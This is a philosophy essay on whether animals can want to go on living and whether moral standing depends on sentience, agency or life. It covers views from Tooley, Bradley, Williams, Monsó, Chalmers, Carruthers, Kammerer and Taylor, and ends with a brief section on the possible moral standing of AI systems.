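The first step of his argument is the most doubtful. We may need a full sentence to describe a desire precisely, but a being can have that desire without understanding the sentence. A toddler can want her father without having the concept of fatherhood, and a trapped fox can want to get out without having the concept of a trap.

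Tooley's conclusion is more plausible for the desire to go on living than for desires in general, because it is hard to see how an animal could want its life to continue if it couldn't represent its future in any way. But the necessary concept may be simpler than he suggests. Most adults have never thought of themselves as a "continuing subject of experiences and other mental states". A child who asks whether she will still be alive at Christmas has a rougher idea that seems to be enough. Tooley says that adult cats, dogs and polar bears may have what his argument requires.

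Tooley also recognises that people can want to survive without thinking about it. He suggests that when we say a sleeping man wants something, we may mean that he would want it if he were awake. For this reason, Tooley's final requirement is the ability to have the desire, rather than the desire itself, so it does not include a considered decision.

Singer claims that only beings that understand that they exist over time can have preferences about their futures, so other beings have less to lose by dying. Bradley replies that a cow that sees grass on a hill and walks over to eat it seems to want something in the future. He doubts that an animal with memories and expectations lives purely in the moment.

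This is a good reply to the claim that animals have no desires about the future, but it doesn't show that a cow understands that it exists over time. Someone waiting for a bus can expect it to arrive without thinking about their own continued existence. Wanting some grass in a few minutes is also very different from wanting to live for another ten years. Bradley accepts that humans may have more desires of the second kind. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw contrasts an animal that wants a mate now with a person who wants to settle down and raise a family.

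### Desires that give someone a reason to live

In his 1973 paper "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams offered another way to understand wanting to live. He distinguished between conditional desires, which depend on being alive, and categorical desires, which don't. Gorman (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to keep wearing youthful clothes if they live into their nineties. That desire gives them no reason to live that long. But a novelist who wants to finish her book has a reason to stay alive until it is done.

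Williams's title refers to a character who has lived for over three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has become so bored that nothing gives her a reason to continue, and she refuses to take another dose. She has to decide carefully whether to live, but most people never do. In Williams's view, our categorical desires usually give us a reason to go on living before we ask whether we should. The novelist may never have asked, because she has been thinking about her book.

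Belshaw argues that death is bad only for beings with categorical desires, and that animals don't have them. Bower and Fischer (2017) explain in *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death* that if Belshaw is right, killing an animal may deprive it of good experiences but doesn't harm it.

Bradley thinks that cows can easily have categorical desires. Suppose a cow is walking towards some grass when a cannonball kills it. The cow just wanted the grass, and its desire wasn't conditional on its being alive. If anything, he says, people who have a low opinion of cows' minds should find it harder to believe that cows have conditional desires, since these are more complicated.

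Hunger causes the cow to want this particular grass now, but it isn't a condition within that desire. Similarly, a man may want to marry someone because he loves her, but his desire isn't "to marry her if I still love her". This may seem to contradict Gorman's claim that wanting to eat whenever one is hungry is a conditional desire, but he is describing a general policy, not a desire for particular food now.

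Bradley's example makes categorical desires less impressive. Wanting the grass gives the cow a reason to live for a few more minutes, after which it will presumably want more. Williams was interested in desires that could give a whole life a direction, and nothing in the example suggests that cows have those. Bradley recognises that the disagreement is partly about how to use Williams's term.

Ruth Cigman sets a much higher standard. She thinks a being with categorical desires must understand death as the permanent end of its future, or understand that idea but reject it because it believes in immortality. Bradley objects that death would then not be bad for infants or toddlers, who don't understand it. He also imagines two people, Ann and Beth, who both have false beliefs about death. Ann thinks it is a radical transition to an afterlife, while Beth doesn't think it is radical at all. It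 would be strange if this difference made death bad for Ann but harmless for Beth.

He argues more generally that something can be bad for us even if we can't understand why. A radioactive gas can harm a family that has never heard of radiation. This is convincing, but it concerns what is bad for someone, not what they want. The fact that the gas is harmful doesn't mean the family wants to avoid it.

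### Losing by dying without wanting to live

*Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015) contrasts views like Belshaw's with deprivation views, on which death is bad for someone because it takes away good things they would otherwise have had. Bradley defends a deprivation view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cow's life so far has a value of 40 and the rest would add 20. If the cow dies now, its whole life is worth 40 instead of 60, so it loses 20. This calculation doesn't involve any desire to live.

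Bradley thinks that animals can lose by dying even if well-being depends entirely on desires. He and Kris McDaniel argue that a desire can be cancelled, as well as satisfied or frustrated. If someone wants an umbrella tomorrow on the condition that it rains, and it stays dry, the lack of an umbrella doesn't frustrate her desire, because the desire no longer applies.

Suppose a satisfied desire counts as +1, a frustrated one as −1 and a cancelled one as 0. If death cancels a desire that would otherwise have been satisfied, the animal gets 0 instead of +1, which is still a loss, though a smaller one than if death had frustrated the desire. The animal also loses the satisfaction of desires it would have formed later.

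Defenders of categorical desires can point to a bedridden woman who is tired of living and wants painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive. Her death doesn't seem bad for her, even though it cancels her desire for painkillers, which someone would have satisfied. Bradley answers that she wants the painkillers only to stop the pain, which death also stops. By contrast, a cow wants to eat grass for its own sake, and death doesn't satisfy that desire.

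Jeff McMahan adds that a future good matters less to an animal now if few memories, desires and other psychological links connect it to its future self. In the example with invented numbers, weak links might reduce the cow's loss from 20 to 10. He still thinks death is bad for cows. It would be hard to show that cows have no such links, since a cow that plans a route to some grass has to keep wanting the grass on the way.

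These arguments make it plausible that a cow can lose a lot by dying even if it has never wanted to go on living. They don't show that it has this desire, but they make it matter less whether it does.

### What animals might know about death

If wanting to go on living requires some idea of not going on, it matters whether animals understand death. In *Playing Possum* (2024), the philosopher Susana Monsó argues that researchers have looked for too sophisticated a concept of death. Adult humans know that death is inevitable, happens to everyone and will one day happen to them. Monsó's minimal concept requires an animal to understand only that a dead individual doesn't do what living members of its kind usually do, and that this is permanent.

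One of Monsó's examples comes from wild chimpanzees in Uganda. When a female appeared with an albino infant, others in the group made the kind of calls they use for dangerous animals, and some of them killed the infant. Afterwards, members of the group approached and inspected the body with apparent curiosity and little sign of fear. Monsó thinks they may have understood that the infant could no longer do anything. This fits the first part of her concept quite well. The second part is harder to show, because the chimpanzees might have been just as relaxed if they had merely noticed that the infant wasn't moving.

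Monsó's best-known example is the opossum, which responds to danger by going limp, cooling down, letting its tongue hang out and producing a foul smell. The opossum probably doesn't know that it is imitating a corpse, but Monsó argues that the display is better evidence of what its predators understand. She thinks it resembles death in so many ways because predators that recognised death spared the opossums that imitated it best. But there are simpler explanations. The smell might put predators off by suggesting rotten meat, and a predator might loosen its grip on anything that stops struggling, without thinking of it as dead.

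Even if Monsó is right about these animals, they may understand death only in others. A lion could know that a dead zebra won't get up again without realising that the same could happen to a lion. To want its own life to continue, an animal would have to apply some idea of death to itself, and there is much less evidence that any nonhuman animal does this.

The example of the poisoned water suggests what better evidence might look like. An animal would have to learn that something had killed another animal and avoid it for that reason, even though the thing had never hurt or frightened it. Researchers would have to rule out that the animal had just become afraid of the thing by seeing the other animal die. They would not need to find out whether it had weighed up the value of its life, because a person can avoid the poison without doing that.

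## Does moral standing depend on feeling, on having goals, or on either?

A cow can lose a lot by dying, even if it has never wanted to go on living. Few people would say the same of an oak, although an oak also keeps itself alive and may have centuries left to live. Most people doubt that felling an oak wrongs the tree, though it may wrong the tree's owner or the owls nesting in it. If having a goal is enough for moral standing, that doubt may be mistaken.

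The answer affects how people treat very large numbers of animals. Mikhalevich and Powell (2020) report in *Minds without spines* that cephalopods and crustaceans have gained some recognition in ethics and policy, while most arthropods, including insects, still receive no moral consideration. Godfrey-Smith points out that using insects for protein, as some people now recommend, would involve massive numbers of them.

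### The sentience principle

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer later called the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests at all". Godfrey-Smith sums up this tradition as the sentience principle, which holds that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration.

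The "all" half means that if a crab can suffer, its suffering counts morally, however unlike us it is, though it may count for less than something else at stake. The "only" half excludes anything that never feels good or bad, whatever it does. That includes plants and machines if they feel nothing.

Most critics attack the "only" half. The dispute matters if some agents feel nothing. If Wilcox were right that all agents feel and all feeling beings are agents, the same beings would count whichever capacity we chose.

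### Purpose without pleasure

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers tests the principle with imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans consciously see, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still have goals, and a Vulcan might work on a scientific problem for years because she judges it important, although solving it won't please her. Because her experiences have no valence, she isn't sentient in the narrow sense.

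Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human for the same reason. He supports this by considering people whose feelings are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is strange that the slight change from faint feelings to none should make a huge moral difference. If they matter less, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people who feel things strongly, which is hard to accept.

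A defender of the sentience principle can answer that standing depends on whether anything feels good or bad to a being, not on how strongly, just as someone needs only one share to be a shareholder. This position is consistent, but it assumes that nothing can matter to a Vulcan, which Chalmers denies.

The philosopher Declan Smithies argues that a being without pleasant or unpleasant feelings has no reasons that justify what it does. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on radios but doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. The urge seems to give him no good reason to turn them on. Chalmers replies that the Vulcan differs from Radioman because she thinks science is important and can act on that judgement.

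That is a real difference, but the intuition about Vulcans is less reliable than Chalmers suggests. It is hard to picture someone devoting years to a problem without imagining that she feels some satisfaction when she solves it. There are also no known people who are Vulcans. The closest case Chalmers gives is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive feelings.

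Even if Vulcans matter, some experiences may not confer moral standing. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It is hard to see how anything could make the blob's life better or worse, and Chalmers is unsure about this case. The Vulcan seems to matter partly because she thinks and has projects, which raises the question of whether her projects would still matter if she experienced nothing.

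The table shows which beings would have moral standing on four views, assuming that the robot and the oak feel nothing and that only the robot represents its goals.

| What gives a being moral standing | Dog | Vulcan | Unfeeling robot that acts on goals | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience in the narrow sense | Yes | No | No | No |
| Any felt experience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Either felt experience or agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
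| Being alive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Frustration that nobody feels

In *Consider the agent in the arthropod*, Delon, Cook and colleagues (2020) argue that agency is enough for moral standing. By agency they mean more than minimal agency; a being must be able to act flexibly on representations of possible goals. An ant might have this capacity if it avoids something because it has learned to associate it with bodily harm. They would grant such an ant moral standing even if we knew that it felt nothing. In *Agential value*, Delon holds that either feeling or agency is enough for moral standing, but that merely being alive is not.

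According to one argument, a being has moral standing if its life can go well or badly. An agent's life goes better when it achieves its aims and worse when something thwarts them, so on this view an agent has standing whether or not it feels anything.

Delon and colleagues rely on desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, on which a person is better off when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. On these theories, a frustrated desire can be bad for someone who never feels the frustration. Suppose a novelist leaves the only copy of her finished book with a friend and moves abroad. The friend's house burns down with the book inside, and the novelist never finds out. Many people would say that this is bad for her, although it never causes her distress. Anyone who thinks that frustration is bad for no one unless somebody feels it would have to disagree.

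The example shows that an unfelt frustration can be bad for someone who has feelings, but not that it can be bad for something that has never felt anything. Chalmers tentatively suggests that consciousness is what makes things meaningful to a being, so that friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires can be valuable for it. On that view, the novelist's loss is bad for her even though she doesn't feel it, but a loss would not be bad for a robot that lacks consciousness.

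Delon could fairly ask why a general capacity for experience should make a difference when the novelist never experiences this particular loss, and Chalmers calls his own explanation speculative. But when we judge that the fire was bad for her, we think about what the book meant to her. If the robot has no experiences, it isn't clear that anything means something to it. Agency theorists still need a reason to think that an unfeeling being's goals matter for that being's sake.

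Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, thinks it is still reasonable to doubt that arthropods have felt experience, and that we would make more progress if we stopped treating such experience as necessary for moral standing. Goals are probably easier to study than feelings, which makes agency a convenient criterion but not necessarily the right one. Harnad, in his post on Jamieson's view of agency, calls it "grotesque" to theorise about unfeeling agents while people harm so many animals that clearly do feel. That is a reason to help those animals first, but it doesn't show that unfeeling agents lack moral standing.

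### Do a bee's desires make a claim on us?

Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, also thinks desires matter more than feelings, but he draws a very different conclusion about insects. He begins with patients on certain forms of morphine, who say their pain feels the same but they no longer care about it. We don't feel sorry for them, so he concludes that pain matters morally because the person wants it to stop. But the case fits the sentience principle equally well, because the drug also seems to remove the pain's unpleasantness.

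Carruthers argues that bees have desires. In one experiment, researchers trained some bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake, and others to visit one on the shore at the same distance from the hive. When the researchers made the sugar solution in both feeders much stronger, both groups danced in the hive, which directs other bees to food. Many of the bees that followed these dances flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake. More of them set out as the researchers moved the boat towards the far shore, so they weren't just afraid of water. Carruthers thinks bees combine goals with information about places in a simple form of practical reasoning. If so, a bee can fail to get what it wants.

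But Carruthers denies that a bee's frustration gives us any duty to the bee. He thinks it makes sympathy possible but not compulsory. If a man who watched a killer murder his family later found the killer sinking in quicksand and calling for help, nobody could blame the man for feeling no sympathy, although the killer's desperation would be real. Carruthers accepts that the bee, unlike the killer, is innocent, but he thinks that being an invertebrate might also cancel a claim to sympathy.

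He says a boy who pulls the legs off ants for fun still does wrong, because he believes he is making them suffer, and enjoying that will damage his character. But he takes it as given that insects have no direct moral claim on us, and calls the opposite belief "a serious moral perversion". If bees can suffer, his view conflicts with the "all" half of the sentience principle.

Carruthers expects most people to share his conviction, but he also says that most people probably don't believe insects have minds. Their indifference may therefore depend on a belief he has just argued is false. If someone steps on ants because she thinks they are tiny machines, her indifference isn't evidence that ants with desires wouldn't matter.

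### Ethics without feeling

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that we should stop basing moral standing on felt experience altogether. He assumes materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of physical processes. Our experiences don't seem like physical processes when we attend to them, so if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about what they are. He bases two arguments on this.

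One of Kammerer's objections to basing moral standing on feeling concerns other species. Suppose scientists discover that felt experience in people is a certain way of sharing information across the brain. A bee's brain will share information in a way that resembles ours in some respects but not others. There may then be no fact about whether the bee has felt experience, only a decision about how to use the words. Kammerer thinks moral standing can't depend on a decision like that.

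The other concerns our confidence that pain is bad. Our own pain seems obviously bad when we attend to it, but if introspection is wrong about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how bad pain is.

Kammerer thinks we could instead say that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. We can define desires by what they do, so he thinks there will be a fact about which animals have them. He also expects some desires to matter more than others. They range from the most basic preferences, which some researchers attribute even to bacteria, to a person's wish to go on caring about something.

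The first problem applies to desires more than he suggests. Whether a bacterium's swimming expresses a desire depends on how we define "desire", which is also a decision about words. If treating desire as a matter of degree solves this problem, treating feeling the same way may solve it too. Godfrey-Smith expects sentience to come in degrees, and suggests that the more clearly sentient a being is, the more consideration its interests deserve.

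The argument about introspection is harder to answer. We might be right that pain is bad even if we are wrong about what pain is, just as people knew that fire burns long before they knew what fire is. But people could check that fire burns by watching what it did to wood, and there is no comparable way to check that pain is bad. Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer, and Kammerer (2024) has replied in *Sentientism still under threat*.

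### A good of one's own

Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, extends moral concern to everything alive. He thinks every organism has a good of its own. Water is good for an oak, for example, whether or not the oak wants it. According to *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, a summary of his position, he holds that all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth.

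Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's view would make killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person. Taylor's *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) argues that his outlook is reasonable. But if a wildflower and a person have equal worth, it is hard to see why picking the flower to wear it would need less justification than murder. Taylor's view would be easier to accept without the claim of equal worth, since a tree could then have a little moral standing and a person much more. Even then, we would need a reason to think that because water is good for an oak, we owe it to the oak to leave it some.

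Godfrey-Smith sees no deep difference between the good that a plant seeks and the good that an animal seeks through feeling. He still thinks agency doesn't matter morally without sentience. But among beings that feel, he thinks it can matter a great deal, and not only because of how it affects their feelings. For instance, we may wrong an adult by overruling her choices for her own good, even if she ends up happier.

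This combination fits most of the cases well. It explains why the novelist's unfelt loss matters and a primrose's wasted nectar doesn't. Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim to have discovered that it is true, because he thinks we decide which beings to consider morally, even though we discover which ones are sentient. He also thinks some of these decisions are more reasonable than others.

### How far standing would spread

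Delon says some robots and AI systems could have moral standing even if they aren't sentient, so we can ask how to treat them before settling whether they feel. Chalmers thinks AI systems may become conscious before they can feel pleasure or pain, because engineers have a better idea of how to build perception and thought than how to build feelings. If moral standing required the capacity for pleasure or pain, people could treat such systems as tools, which he thinks might be a moral catastrophe. A common worry about basing moral standing on agency is that it would include too much. A simple program can represent outcomes and change its choices when their value changes, and someone could run a million copies of it overnight. Agency theorists can require more flexible or better integrated goals, but then they have to explain why the extra complexity matters morally if feeling doesn't.

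Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Chalmers imagines "zombies", beings as much like humans as possible but with no experience. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. But he would kill a conscious chicken to save a whole planet of zombies, because he might be wrong about whether zombies matter. He says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of the chicken.

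The same reasoning gives strange results for bacteria. Suppose a course of antibiotics kills a trillion of them, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that each matters as much as a chicken. The expected loss is

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1,000 chickens

Hardly anyone would refuse the antibiotics for that reason. We seem to need some minimum evidence before a possibility counts, and Birch's idea of a sentience candidate provides one for feeling. It is harder to set a minimum for agents that don't feel, because we could learn everything about an ant's goals and still not know whether goals matter in a being that feels nothing.
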